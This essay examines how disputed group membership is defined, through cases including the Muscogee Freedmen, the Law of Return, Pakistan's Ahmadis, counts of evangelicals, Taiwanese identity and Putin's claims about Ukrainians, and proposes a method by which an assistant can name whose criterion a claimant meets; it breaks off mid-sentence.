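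In February 2021, the Cherokee Nation's own Supreme Court went further, declaring in *In re Cherokee Nation* that Freedmen have rights equal to those of Cherokees by blood. According to the U.S. Department of the Interior, the justices were unanimous and treated the federal ruling as binding on the Nation. They removed the words "by blood" from the Nation's constitution, calling them "illegal, obsolete and repugnant to the ideal of liberty" (quoted in Native News Online). About 8,500 enrolled Freedmen descendants, who could already vote, gained the right to run for tribal office.

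It isn't obvious whether the ruling counts as the group's own decision. A scholar of Cherokee law and history argues in GLOBALCIT's *Who gets Cherokee citizenship has long been a struggle* that it continued the Cherokee Nation's long contest with the federal government over which of them may decide who is a citizen. People who agree about who belongs can also disagree about who had the authority to decide. Charli Barnoski, a Cherokee citizen, supported the Freedmen but told The World (2021) that the change was illegal because only the people could amend the constitution.

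The Muscogee dispute has had the same result in court but not in practice. Rhonda Grayson and Jeffrey Kennedy descend from people on the Creek Freedmen roll. The Nation's Citizenship Board rejected their applications in 2019 because its 1979 constitution restricts citizenship to Creeks "by blood" and their descendants. They won in the Muscogee (Creek) Nation Supreme Court in *Citizenship Board of the Muscogee (Creek) Nation v. Rhonda K. Grayson* (2025).

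The justices agreed that the Nation has a sovereign right to define its membership, but only within its treaties, because its own constitution bases its political jurisdiction on them. The Board argued that the 1866 treaty lacks words such as "forever", so the Nation could still change its mind. The justices replied that the treaty covers "descendants" without setting an end point. As evidence of how Creek leaders understood the treaty at the time, they noted that three African Creek towns had representatives in the legislature under the 1867 constitution, and that the Creek Supreme Court of 1886 recognised the freed people's rights. Congress had never repealed the promise. The justices therefore struck "by blood" from the constitution and ordered the Board to grant citizenship to the two applicants and to anyone else who could prove descent from either roll.

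The following month Principal Chief David Hill ordered the Board to accept Freedmen applications but not to process them. According to The Independent, his reason was that only the tribal council and the voters may amend the constitution. The principal chief of the neighbouring Seminole Nation backed him, citing the Muscogee Nation's right to govern its internal affairs, in a statement printed in The Seminole Producer's *Seminole Nation Chief Lauds Executive Order From Chief David Hill*. NonDoc, an Oklahoma news site, reports that in December the Board told the court of a proposal to require descent from someone on the Dunn Roll, a list finished in 1869. The justices had named a different list. Meanwhile the Nation held its 2025 elections without the Freedmen descendants.

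The conflict between the branches grew in April 2026, when the National Council passed a vote of no confidence in five justices with only one member opposed (Tulsa Flyer, 2026). On 12 May three justices refused to hold the chief in contempt. The Muscogee (Creek) Nation Supreme Court's *Order Denying Respondents' Motions for Contempt* (2026) finds that officials had taken steps to comply, though "not at the speed this Court would prefer", and leaves the timing and the necessary legislation to the political branches. The justices also warned that the Nation's sovereignty rests largely on the 1866 treaty, so it would be dangerous to enforce only the terms that people like.

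Grayson and Kennedy still had no citizenship cards when they sued in federal court on 23 July 2026, exactly a year after their victory, according to ABC News' *Black members of Oklahoma Native American tribe file federal lawsuit* (2026). One of their lawyers said there are about 100,000 Black Creeks in the United States. Law360's *Muscogee Chief Says Court Can't Grant Freedmen Citizenship* reports that Hill asked the judge to dismiss the case, again arguing that citizenship requires a constitutional amendment.

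Suppose a Freedmen descendant asks an assistant whether she is a Muscogee citizen. The Nation's highest court has ruled that she is entitled to citizenship, but its executive has refused to issue the card she would need to vote. She needs to know both facts, and the assistant cannot decide which officials to believe by following the group's rule.

### Three criteria at once in Australia

Since around 1980, Australian federal agencies have counted a person as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander if the person has Indigenous ancestors, identifies as Indigenous and is accepted by an Indigenous community. Justice Gerard Brennan gave a similar test in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)*, the 1992 High Court decision that recognised Indigenous people's title to their traditional land. His version requires acceptance by elders or others with traditional authority.

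Each criterion covers a weakness in the others. Someone who sincerely repeats a false family story does not meet the descent criterion. A person who finds one distant ancestor on a genealogy website meets that criterion, but probably no community recognises them. The authorities can't assign the identity to people who don't want it, as Australian governments did for much of the twentieth century.

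The test disadvantages people who can meet only part of it for reasons outside their control. Governments took many Aboriginal children from their families, so those children's descendants may have no records and no community that knows them. In *Shaw v Wolf* (1998), a dispute over who could stand in an Aboriginal election in Tasmania, Justice Ron Merkel of the Federal Court accepted that identification and community recognition can help to prove descent when documents are missing. He also regretted that a parliament and a court that did not represent Aboriginal people had to decide the matter.

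The High Court applied the test to deportation in *Love v Commonwealth* (2020). Daniel Love was born in Papua New Guinea and Brendan Thoms in New Zealand. Both had lived in Australia since childhood and said that they were Aboriginal, but neither had become a citizen. They lost their visas after criminal convictions, and the government planned to deport them under its constitutional power over "aliens". The court held, by four votes to three, that Aboriginal Australians who meet the *Mabo* test cannot be aliens, whatever their citizenship. Thoms met the test, but the judges in the majority could not agree on whether Love did, because the facts before them did not settle whether his community accepted him.

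Chief Justice Susan Kiefel dissented, objecting that the test would let an Indigenous group decide who falls outside a power of the national parliament, which would give the group a kind of sovereignty that *Mabo* had not recognised. Her objection shows why the consequences of membership matter. Few Australians mind if elders decide who belongs when the question is who may speak at a ceremony, but the same decision can now stop a deportation.

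Shayne Montgomery, the man at the centre of a later case, was born in New Zealand and had no Aboriginal ancestors, but the Mununjali people had adopted him into their culture and recognised him as one of them. A Federal Court judge ruled in his favour in 2021. The government appealed and asked the High Court to overturn *Love* as well, but a new government dropped the appeal in 2022. That left *Love* in place, and the High Court did not decide whether a community's acceptance can make up for missing descent. Montgomery is not Aboriginal under the three-part test as agencies usually state it. The Mununjali disagree, and an argument from collective self-determination seems to favour them.

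### Being Jewish and being allowed to immigrate

Branches of Judaism differ on who is Jewish. Under traditional rabbinic law, a person is Jewish if their mother was Jewish when they were born or if they converted before a rabbinical court. People born Jewish remain Jewish even if they join another religion. Orthodox rabbis apply these rules and generally reject conversions by the more liberal branches. The Reform movement in the United States decided in 1983 to presume that a child with one Jewish parent, whether mother or father, is Jewish, but it expects the child to confirm this through public acts such as a naming ceremony or a bar mitzvah.

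Israel has a separate rule for immigration, the Law of Return of 1950, which gave every Jew the right to settle in the country but did not define "Jew". The missing definition became a problem when Oswald Rufeisen applied to immigrate under the law. He was born to Jewish parents in Poland and rescued Jews from the ghetto in Mir during the Second World War. He became a Catholic while hiding in a convent and later joined the Carmelite order as Brother Daniel. He argued that he was still a Jew, both by nationality and under rabbinic law.

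In 1962 Israel's Supreme Court ruled by four votes to one that Rufeisen, a Catholic friar, was not a Jew under the Law of Return. Most of the judges accepted that rabbinic law might count him as a Jew, but held that the statute was secular and used the word in its ordinary sense. They reasoned that ordinary Jews would not call a Catholic friar a Jew. The religious criterion was more inclusive in this case than the secular one. Rufeisen stayed in Israel and became a citizen by naturalisation.

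In 1970, the Israeli parliament added a definition of a Jew to the Law of Return, after the Supreme Court had ordered officials to register the children of a Jewish naval officer and his non-Jewish wife as Jews by nationality. The law defines a Jew as someone who was born to a Jewish mother or has converted and "who is not a member of another religion". The same amendment extended the right to immigrate to the children and grandchildren of Jews and to their spouses, without defining them as Jews. It excluded people who had been Jews and had voluntarily changed their religion.

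An invented family shows how much these rules differ. Josef Stern is Jewish and his wife Maria is not. They raise a son, Daniel, and a daughter, Eva, in an American Reform synagogue. Daniel has a daughter, Nina, with his first wife, who is not Jewish, and brings Nina up in the same synagogue. He later marries Miriam, whose mother was Jewish, and they have two children, Adam and Rachel, who grow up as practising Jews. Adam remains one, while Rachel becomes a Catholic at thirty. Eva marries a man who isn't Jewish, and they bring up their son Paul without any religion.

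| Josef's grandchild | Jewish under Orthodox law | Jewish under the American Reform rule | A Jew under the Law of Return | May immigrate under the Law of Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nina | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rachel | Yes | No | No | No |
| Paul | No | No | No | Yes |

Paul isn't Jewish under any of these rules, but he may move to Israel under the Law of Return because his grandfather was a Jew. An Orthodox rabbi would consider Rachel Jewish, but the law doesn't give her the same right. An assistant that told Paul "you qualify for the Law of Return, so you are Jewish" would mislead him, because rabbinical courts control Jewish marriage in Israel and would not let him marry as a Jew. It would also be wrong to tell him that he can't immigrate because he isn't Jewish.

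Both parts of the Israeli law remain in dispute. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that people who convert in Israel through the Reform and Conservative movements count as Jews under the Law of Return, although the state's rabbinical courts don't accept their conversions. Several parties in the coalition that took office in December 2022 wanted to abolish the grandchildren's right to immigrate, but parliament had not done so by the end of 2025.

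### A religious rule as an ethnic test

In Britain, the Orthodox rule conflicted with discrimination law. JFS, a Jewish state school in London, had more applicants than places and gave priority to children whom the Office of the Chief Rabbi recognised as Jewish. It turned down a boy, known in the case as M, whose father was Jewish and whose Italian mother had converted from Catholicism to Judaism through a non-Orthodox synagogue. M practised Judaism, but the Office did not recognise his mother's conversion and so did not consider him Jewish.

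The UK Supreme Court ruled for the family in December 2009, with five of the nine judges finding direct racial discrimination. Under the Race Relations Act 1976, race included ethnic origin, and the majority reasoned that a test of whether a child's mother is Jewish is a test of the child's ethnic origin. The school's reasons for using the test were religious, and the judges took care to say that nobody had behaved immorally, but a good motive is no defence to direct discrimination. They also noted the odd result that the policy would have favoured a child of atheists over M if the child's mother was Jewish by birth.

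Lord Rodger, dissenting, thought the majority had misunderstood the Chief Rabbi's rule by looking at it from outside. The rabbis were applying a religious law, and M would have qualified if his mother had converted in an Orthodox court, whatever her ancestry. This is a good objection. The majority answered that descent still decided the outcome, because M's eligibility depended entirely on his mother's status and not on his own faith or practice.

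The judges decided that a state-funded school could not ration its places by that criterion. They did not rule on whether M was Jewish, and rabbis remained free to use the criterion for marriages and synagogue membership. JFS changed its admissions policy to give priority for religious practice, such as attending synagogue. In Josef Stern's family, the old policy would have favoured Rachel over Nina, while under the new one their priority would have depended on their religious practice. The Equality Act 2010, which replaced the 1976 Act, also treats ethnic origins as part of race.

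### The Ahmadis in Pakistan

Pakistan is the hardest case for the view that the law should decide who belongs to a group. Ahmadis follow Mirza Ghulam Ahmad, who founded their movement in Punjab in 1889. They consider themselves Muslims and accept the Quran. Most believe Ahmad was a prophet subordinate to Muhammad, while a smaller branch based in Lahore regards him only as a reformer. Most other Muslims hold that no prophet can come after Muhammad and that Ahmadis are therefore outside Islam.

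In September 1974, after anti-Ahmadi riots, Pakistan's parliament amended the constitution without a dissenting vote. Under the amendment, a person is not a Muslim "for the purposes of the Constitution or law" if they do not believe in the absolute finality of Muhammad's prophethood, or if they recognise a later claimant as a prophet or religious reformer. Including reformers extended the exclusion to the Lahore branch of the Ahmadis.

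General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had taken power in a coup, added criminal penalties by ordinance in 1984. Section 298-C of the penal code makes it a crime for an Ahmadi to pose as a Muslim, to call his faith Islam or to preach it. Section 298-B forbids Ahmadis to call their place of worship a mosque or to use the Muslim call to prayer. Each offence carries up to three years in prison and a fine, so a Pakistani Ahmadi can go to prison for calling himself a Muslim, the answer that follows from self-identification.

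The Supreme Court of Pakistan upheld the ordinance in *Zaheeruddin v State* (1993). The majority compared the sacred terms of Islam to trademarks, reasoning that Muslims may stop Ahmadis from using them just as a company may stop a competitor from selling goods under its name. The comparison is inexact because nobody owns the word "Muslim" the way a company owns a trademark. Established members make a similar argument in other disputes, that a shared name loses its meaning if anyone can take it.

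Pakistan has not relaxed the law much since. In 2024 the Supreme Court freed an Ahmadi man on bail and remarked that Ahmadis may practise their faith in private. Clerics and crowds protested, and that August the judges deleted the disputed passages. Both sections of the penal code were still in force in 2025. Pakistanis who want a passport that describes them as Muslim must also sign a declaration that Ahmad was an impostor.

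### What separates a tribe's rule from a state's decree

In both Santa Clara's ordinance and Pakistan's laws, a governing body excluded people who said they belonged. Someone who accepts the ordinance as self-determination but rejects the laws as persecution needs to explain the difference.

The answer depends partly on who made the rule. The Pueblo's council governs only the Pueblo. Pakistan's parliament represents one country's citizens, including Christians and Hindus, and Muslims in Indonesia or Senegal never authorised it to decide who shares their religion. Zia had not won an election. But this difference matters less because Muslim bodies elsewhere have reached the same conclusion. The Muslim World League, based in Mecca, declared Ahmadis to be outside Islam in April 1974, months before Pakistan's parliament acted. An assistant can accurately report that most Muslim religious authorities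 do not accept Ahmadis as Muslims.

The rules also apply to different people. A tribal roll determines who may vote in the tribe's elections and share its land. The Ahmadis were not asking for a share in anything that belonged to other Muslims. They had their own mosques and leaders, and the 1984 ordinance imposed rules on their religious life.

The penalties also differ in kind. The Pueblo's rule could do serious harm, since the Martinez children stood to lose their home. But the Pueblo did not punish Audrey Martinez for calling herself a Santa Claran, and she could go on saying so publicly. Pakistan does punish Ahmadis for calling themselves Muslims, and a policeman who arrests an Ahmadi for this is enforcing a criterion against someone who never accepted it. A mosque committee that refuses to let an Ahmadi lead prayers is acting like the Pueblo, because it withholds a role that it has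 the power to give.

An assistant should therefore treat the Pakistani law as a fact about how Pakistan classifies Ahmadis. A user filling in a Pakistani passport form needs to know that classification and what the declaration says. A user in Canada who asks whether Ahmadis are Muslims is asking a different question, and a law enforced with prison sentences is poor evidence of what "Muslim" means.

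The distinction works less well for people whom a group excludes unjustly. Santa Clara's ordinance meets every condition, since the Pueblo made it, applied it to its own roll and jailed nobody, but it still treated women worse than men. Canada had a similar rule, but its parliament had imposed it. Under the Indian Act, an Indigenous woman who married a man without Indian status lost her own, while a man who married a woman without status kept his. Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman, complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which found in 1981 that Canada had violated her right to enjoy her culture with other members of her community. Canada changed the law in 1985.

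Lovelace and the Martinez children suffered much the same harm. A defender of collective self-determination can say that outsiders had standing to correct Canada's parliament but not the Pueblo. That may be right about courts, but it doesn't make the Pueblo's rule fair. An assistant has no power over the roll, so it can state the rule accurately and also tell a user who asks that the rule discriminated by sex.

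Self-determination also faces a basic difficulty, which the political theorist Frederick Whelan called the boundary problem in 1983. If the members of a group vote on who belongs, somebody must already have decided who may vote. In the Muscogee dispute, Chief Hill holds that only an amendment approved by the citizens can admit the Freedmen descendants, who can't vote on it because the Board has not admitted them. The Nation's justices avoided the problem by relying on a promise that earlier Creek leaders had made in a treaty. Audrey Martinez had no treaty to rely on and could turn only to the council that had passed the ordinance.

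## The case for definitions made by outside observers

The council that kept Audrey Martinez off the Pueblo's roll had a stake in the decision, because it determined who would share land and votes with the council's people. Claimants have a stake too. An assistant could avoid relying on either side by using the definition of an outside observer, such as a scholar or survey researcher.

### One rule for every group

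Observers can apply the same rule to every group. Suppose a student asks an assistant whether Latter-day Saints, Jehovah's Witnesses and the Salvation Army are Christians. If the assistant takes each group's word, it has to accept anyone who claims the name. If it asks established members, they may reject a disliked church but accept a popular one with similar beliefs. An observer who chooses a rule beforehand can judge all three by it, and readers can check the results.

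Observers also tend to have less at stake in the answer. For example, a demographer who reclassifies Latter-day Saints does not gain converts or lose land as a result.

A definition that requires a single feature often excludes groups whose membership hardly anyone doubts. The Salvation Army doesn't baptise, so a definition of Christianity that required baptism would exclude it. Many scholars therefore classify by a cluster of features, where a group needs enough of them to belong but no particular one. The idea owes much to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that games share no one feature but resemble each other in overlapping ways, like members of a family. The criteria for autism work partly like this, since a person needs at least two of four kinds of restricted or repetitive behaviour.

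A simple cluster for Christianity might use five features and require any three:

| Feature | Catholics | Salvation Army | Latter-day Saints | Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regard Jesus as the saviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use the Bible as scripture in worship | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Baptise with water | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hold a communion rite | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Believe in the Trinity | Yes | Yes | No | No |
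| Total | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Both the Salvation Army and the Latter-day Saints pass. But a critic who thinks the Trinity matters most could give it three points instead of one and require a total of five. The Salvation Army would then score five and pass, while the Latter-day Saints would score four and fail, although no fact about either church has changed. With a cluster definition, people still disagree, but about which features to count and how to weight them. That is some progress, because the critic has to state the weights and apply them to every other church.

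### Three ways to count evangelicals

Evangelicalism is a Protestant movement that stresses conversion and the authority of the Bible. Pollsters began asking about it in the 1970s, after the presidential candidate Jimmy Carter said he was "born again", according to Christianity Today's *Who Are Evangelicals?* (2025). Scholars still disagree about what the word means. The historian Matthew Avery Sutton has argued that it is really a political label, while David Bebbington and Thomas Kidd define it by theology.

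The easiest method is to ask people whether they belong. In Pew's 2014 survey of American religion, 35% of adults said they were born-again or evangelical Christians, a figure that included Catholics who said yes. In 2021 Pew reported that 24% of adults were Protestants who described themselves this way. The sociologist Robert Wuthnow doubts that such answers mean much, because many people thought of themselves as evangelical only when pollsters asked during an election.

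Pew Research Center's main method starts from denomination to sort Protestants into evangelical, mainline and historically Black traditions. A Southern Baptist counts as evangelical, for example, and a member of the American Baptist Churches as mainline. Pew uses the "born-again or evangelical" question only for people who give a vague answer such as "just Baptist". Pew's *2023-24 U.S. Religious Landscape Study Interactive Database* (2025) classifies 23% of adults as evangelical in 2023–24 by this method, or about 60 million people. Christianity Today converts the same percentage into 78 million people, which is 23% of the whole population, including children, whom Pew did not survey.

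The National Association of Evangelicals, an American umbrella body, adopted a belief test in 2015 that it had developed with Lifeway Research, a Christian polling organisation. They began with 17 statements and narrowed them to four, as Christianity Today (2015) reported. LifeWay Research (2015) counts someone as having evangelical beliefs only if they "strongly agree" with all four:

- The Bible is the highest authority for what they believe.
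- It is very important to them personally to encourage non-Christians to trust Jesus as their saviour.
- Jesus's death on the cross is the only sacrifice that could remove the penalty of their sin.
- Only those who trust in Jesus alone receive eternal salvation.

In 2017, 15% of Americans passed the test for evangelical beliefs, according to Christianity Today (2017). The share now looks higher. In Lifeway Research's *2025 State of American Theology Study* (2025), a survey of 3,001 adults, 95% of those with evangelical beliefs agreed that the Bible is completely accurate, compared with 38% of everyone else and 49% overall. These figures imply that about a fifth of the sample passed. It isn't clear whether the beliefs have spread or the samples differ.

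| Method | Share of American adults |
|---|---|
| Self-description, all Christians | 35% (2014) |
| Self-description, Protestants only | 24% (2021) |
| Denomination, with self-description for vague answers | 23% (2023–24) |
| Strong agreement with all four statements | 15% (2017), about 20% (2025) |

Different definitions can produce similar totals but count different people. Only 45% of self-described evangelicals passed the belief test, according to Christian Today's *Fewer than half of 'evangelicals' are actually evangelical, survey finds*. A National Baptist who strongly agrees with all four statements in the test is evangelical by belief, but Pew puts her in the historically Black tradition. A Southern Baptist who never goes to church is evangelical by denomination, and nearly a quarter of the people Pew counts as evangelical say they seldom or never attend services.

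The belief test also weakens the claim that observers are disinterested, since the National Association of Evangelicals was defining its own movement, and in this respect the test resembles a group rule. Passing the test doesn't guarantee orthodoxy. None of its four statements mentions the Trinity, and only 68% of those who passed in 2025 disagreed with the statement that Jesus was a great teacher but not God.

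When a user asks how many evangelicals there are, an assistant should therefore give a number and say how evangelicals were identified. If the user is reading about evangelical voters, self-description is usually the right method, because exit pollsters ask voters what they call themselves.

### How many American Jews?

Pew Research Center's *Jewish Americans in 2020* (2021) classifies 5.8 million adults as Jewish, 2.4% of all American adults. Pew divides them into two categories and reports two other groups that it excludes from the total.

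| Category | Definition | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Jews by religion | Give Judaism, and no other religion, as their religion | 4.2 million |
| Jews of no religion | Have no religion, had a Jewish parent or upbringing, and consider themselves Jewish in some other way | 1.5 million |
| Jewish background (not counted) | Had a Jewish parent or upbringing but fit neither category above | 2.8 million |
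| Jewish affinity (not counted) | Had neither, and aren't Jewish by religion, but consider themselves Jewish in some way | 1.4 million |

In counting Jews, Pew sometimes accepts people's own description of themselves and sometimes overrides it. It excludes the 1.4 million adults with a Jewish affinity and about 200,000 who say they are Jewish by religion but also follow another religion. Yet it counts children whose parents are raising them in both Judaism and another religion, because nobody knows how they will identify as adults.

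In Josef Stern's invented family, Pew would count Nina as Jewish because she practises Judaism, though she has no Jewish mother. It would classify Rachel, who converted to Catholicism, as having a Jewish background. Paul has no religion, so his classification would depend on whether he considers himself Jewish, which is not a criterion under the Law of Return.

Counting adults as Jewish only if their mother was Jewish would raise Pew's total only from 5.8 million to 6.1 million, but it would reclassify more than two million people. About a million of the adults Pew counts did not have a Jewish mother and would be excluded, while 1.3 million who did have one but fall outside Pew's definition would be added. Traditional rabbinic law would still count some of the excluded million as Jewish because they converted.

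Sergio DellaPergola, a demographer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, used the same survey data as Pew but included Jews of no religion only if both their parents were Jewish. By his "core" definition, the United States had slightly more than 6 million Jews of all ages, compared with Pew's 7.5 million. Israel had about 6.8 million at the time, so which country had the world's largest Jewish population depends on the definition.

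Anyone who ignores these categories can misread a newer survey. The Week's *US Christianity's long decline has halted, Pew finds* reports Pew's finding that 1.7% of adults identified as Jewish in 2023–24. That figure covers religious identification, and the matching figure for 2020 was also 1.7%. Comparing it with the broader 2.4% figure from 2020 would wrongly suggest a sharp fall.

Sometimes an observer's method is the only one available. *A Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (Precel, McDonald and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of the text that companies use to train language models came from Jewish American authors. Nobody had recorded the authors' identities, so the researchers used inference methods from Jewish demography, and estimated that such content was over-represented by a factor of roughly 2 to 6.5. These methods can give a sound estimate for a large collection even if they misclassify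 many individuals. An assistant could cite the estimate in a discussion of training data, but shouldn't use the same methods to tell a user that a particular novelist is Jewish.

### Nation, state and citizenship

Observers' definitions matter more when a whole people makes the claim. A nation is a people who see themselves as sharing a history or culture, and who often want to govern themselves. A state is a political body with a government and a territory, and citizenship is a person's legal tie to a state. Many Kurds, for instance, consider themselves a nation, but they have no state of their own, and a Kurd from Diyarbakır is normally a Turkish citizen.

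International lawyers have a well-known definition of a state in the Montevideo Convention, which the United States and other American countries signed in 1933. It requires a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states, but it does not require the people to be a nation.

According to the declaratory theory of statehood, an entity that meets such criteria is a state whether or not others recognise it. This is the view in Article 3 of the convention. According to the constitutive theory, recognition by other states makes an entity a state. This fits some of the facts better, since a government that few others recognise can't join the United Nations or sign most treaties. But it lets interested parties decide, and its supporters have never agreed on how many recognitions are enough. The declaratory theory also has a weakness,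 because the capacity to conduct foreign relations depends partly on whether other governments will cooperate.

The theories lead to different conclusions about Taiwan. In *Taiwan, Identity Politics, and the Changing Status Quo*, Keating (2026) argues that Taiwan meets all four Montevideo criteria, although only 12 countries have diplomatic relations with it. Supporters of the declaratory theory can disagree with him. The international lawyer James Crawford concluded in 2006 that Taiwan was not a state because it had never clearly claimed to be one separate from China. Taiwan's official name is still the Republic of China.

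### Taiwanese, Chinese or both

Whether Taiwan is a state doesn't settle whether its people are Chinese. National Chengchi University in Taipei has asked them since 1992 whether they consider themselves Taiwanese, Chinese or both. In that year, 17.6% said Taiwanese, 25.5% Chinese and 46.4% both. In 4,807 interviews in the first half of 2026, about 63% said Taiwanese, 2.5% Chinese and 30.7% both. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that "Taiwanese" overtook "both" in 2008. The share answering "Taiwanese" has stayed near its present level since 2020.

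These are self-descriptions, but researchers chose the options. *Trends in Core Political Attitudes among Taiwanese*, from National Chengchi University's Election Study Center, gives the Mandarin wording, which uses *Zhongguoren* for "Chinese", a word that suggests belonging to China as a country. The survey doesn't include *huaren*, the Mandarin word for people of Chinese descent or culture. Someone who rejects *Zhongguoren* may accept *huaren*, so an English headline that only 2.5% of Taiwanese people "feel Chinese" overstates the result. Keating adds that the survey has no option for Taiwan's Indigenous peoples. The survey also leaves out Kinmen and Matsu, islands close to the Chinese coast.

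The answers also don't show what people want politically. In the same round of surveys, 34.4% wanted to keep the status quo permanently and 25.5% wanted to keep it and decide later (李, *統或獨？6成民眾選「維持現狀」*, 2026). In a separate 2026 poll, a majority rejected Beijing's "one China principle", under which Taiwan is part of China, as a precondition for talks, but by a much smaller margin than before (Focus Taiwan, *Majority reject 'one China principle,' but opposition drops*, 2026). The analyst who examined the data told Domino Theory that she found no correlation between accepting the principle and identity, though academics had previously assumed the two were related.

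The Chinese government counts the people of Taiwan as part of the Chinese nation and treats this as a reason for unification. Even if shared ancestry and culture made them Chinese in some sense, it would not follow that Beijing should govern them. An assistant that answers "yes, ethnically" when asked whether Taiwanese people are Chinese should make clear that it hasn't answered the political question.

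### Putin's definition of Ukrainians

Vladimir Putin moved more explicitly from a claim about Ukrainians' identity to a claim about how they should be governed in July 2021, seven months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *On the Historical Unity of Russians and Ukrainians*, Putin (2021) maintained that Russians and Ukrainians are "one people". He argued that both descend from the medieval state of Rus and shared a language and the Orthodox faith. He wrote that centuries of Lithuanian and Polish rule produced regional differences, but that the idea of a separate Ukrainian nation had no historical basis. He blamed the Soviet Union for making the division official and for drawing Ukraine's borders at Russia's expense. He concluded that "true sovereignty of Ukraine is possible only in partnership with Russia".

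Concessions in the essay weaken this conclusion. Putin accepted that part of a people can come to see itself as a separate nation, and that others should respect this. He also wrote that individuals have the right to determine their own nationality. But he denied that this was happening freely in Ukraine, where he said the authorities were forcing Russians to change their identity.

Putin's argument does not apply the same rule to everyone. He mentioned Austria and Germany as neighbours that are close in ethnic composition and language yet remain sovereign, and he did not suggest that Austria's sovereignty depends on Germany. KHPG's *Ukrainians resoundingly dismiss Putin’s claims of ‘historical unity’* notes that his reasoning about lost lands would also require Russia to give Kaliningrad to Germany. He relied on common origins and religion and gave little weight to Ukraine's shared citizenship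 and institutions. ICDS's *Vladimir Putin Thinks in Terms of Empire* (2021) criticises him for treating a nation as an ethno-religious community instead of a civic one.

Ukrainians were less united against the essay in 2021 than they later became. Rating Group's *Social and political mood of the population (23-25 July 2021)* (2021) found that 41% of 2,500 people polled agreed that Russians and Ukrainians are one people belonging to "a single historical and spiritual space", while 55% disagreed. The question combined two ideas, which the political scientist Oleksiy Haran told the Kyiv Post had probably raised agreement. When the Razumkov Centre, a Ukrainian research body, asked a narrower question within days, only 12.5% agreed that a separate Ukrainian people had no historical basis, and 70% disagreed. Even among ethnic Russians in Ukraine, more rejected the claim than accepted it.

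Rating Group's *The eighth national poll* (2022) reports that agreement with "one people" fell to 21% in March 2022 and 8% in April, after the invasion. It gives a shorter version of the statement than the earlier report, so part of the fall since 2021 may come from the wording. The polls also left out Crimea and the parts of Donbas that Russia or its proxies already held. But agreement clearly fell. The 41% who agreed in 2021 had also not been asked whether Russia should control their government.

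A defender of observers' definitions can fairly reply that Putin was never a neutral observer, since he wanted power over the people he was classifying. But official classifiers have often worked for rulers. The Russian Empire's 1897 census listed Ukrainian as "Little Russian", a branch of the Russian language, which matched the state's doctrine that Ukrainians were a kind of Russian. An assistant should therefore check who made a definition and what they used it for before treating it as neutral.

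Most scholars of nationalism also include a people's sense of itself in the definition of a nation. By that standard, an assistant can say plainly that Ukrainians are a nation and still explain that Russians and Ukrainians both trace their history to medieval Rus.

### Critics or caretakers

Scholars of religion have argued for decades over whether the people they describe should have a say in the description. Wilfred Cantwell Smith, a Canadian scholar of Islam, argued in *Comparative Religion* (1959) that a statement about a religion is valid only if its believers can acknowledge it. He applied this test to his own work, holding that Muslims had to be able to say "amen" to anything he said about Islam as a living faith. He reasoned that a religion consists of what it means to the people who live by it, so a description they can't recognise must be of something else.

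Smith limited the rule to the faith of living people. He did not extend it to facts about texts and institutions, where an outsider may discover things that believers don't know or won't accept. He also denied that a statement becomes true because believers like it, since "one can flatter or beguile". And he thought an outsider could sometimes explain a faith better than its members had.

In *Critics Not Caretakers* (2001), Russell McCutcheon, a scholar of religion at the University of Alabama, argued that scholars who say only what believers will endorse end up looking after the religion. He thought their job was to explain how people make religious claims and what they use them for, such as making a human arrangement look sacred and beyond question. In his view, believers' accounts are evidence for that work, but believers should not be able to veto its conclusions. His approach would be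 useful for studying Pakistan's laws on the Ahmadis because it directs attention to what politicians gained by defining who is a Muslim.

Neither scholar's approach settles a disputed membership. Latter-day Saints can say "amen" to the statement that they are Christians, but many evangelicals can't, and Smith's rule doesn't determine which believers to ask. His later definition has the same problem. Demarest, in *Toward a World Theology*, reports that Smith called a Christian someone who participates in Christian history, community and culture. Evangelicals who make doctrine the test would not accept that as an account of their faith. A scholar following McCutcheon would study why the two sides want the name, without deciding who is entitled to it.

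Smith also observed that Western scholars could no longer write about Buddhists or Muslims for Western readers alone, because Buddhists and Muslims were reading their books. This applies even more to an assistant, which may get the same question from a Latter-day Saint bishop and a sceptical historian within an hour. When it describes what Latter-day Saints believe about God, the bishop should be able to recognise his faith in the answer. When asked where the Book of Mormon came from, it should report that historians outside the church generally regard it as a nineteenth-century work, and that the church teaches it is a translation of an ancient record. It should include the historians' conclusion even if the bishop objects to it.

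## The case for naming whose criterion is applied

An answer about the Book of Mormon can include both what historians conclude and what the church teaches, as long as the reader can tell the two apart. An assistant can treat disputed membership the same way by giving a criterion-naming answer, in which the assistant states whose test the claimant meets or fails without siding with the claimant, the group, the law or the scholars. A Latter-day Saint and her evangelical critic disagree about whether she is a Christian, but they can both accept an accurate account of how each of them uses the word.

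### Working out the answer

The question "Are Deaf people disabled?" shows how an assistant could reach such an answer:

1. Work out what the user needs the answer for. The conversation often makes this clear. If it doesn't, the assistant can borrow an exercise from Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes how it wants its model Claude to behave. They suggest imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message. Most people who ask this question are probably curious, some are writing an essay, and a few are Deaf and want to know their rights.
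2. List the live criteria. A criterion is live if people also use it to classify other cases and if it could change the answer. Disability law and the view of Deaf people as a linguistic minority both qualify, but a definition that one user has just made up does not.
3. Give the result under each criterion and say who holds it. American law counts Deaf people as disabled, while many Deaf people who sign don't use the word for themselves.
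4. Say which facts nobody disputes. Both sides accept that Deaf signers hear little or nothing and that they have their own languages and culture.
5. Answer directly if the purpose selects one criterion. A Deaf patient who asks whether she can request an interpreter at an American hospital needs the legal criterion, and the answer is yes, whatever she calls herself.

When the purpose of the question makes clear which criterion applies, the assistant should lead with the answer under that criterion and can usually leave out the others. If the likely purposes would lead to different actions, it can answer for the most likely one and ask the user about the rest.

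### Good and bad answers

Suppose a student who has come across the church in a textbook asks whether Latter-day Saints are Christians. A plain "yes" or "no" would hide the disagreement from her. Telling her that "this is a sensitive topic on which people hold many sincere views" would be even less use, because she would learn nothing about the church or the dispute. A good answer can be short and still be specific:

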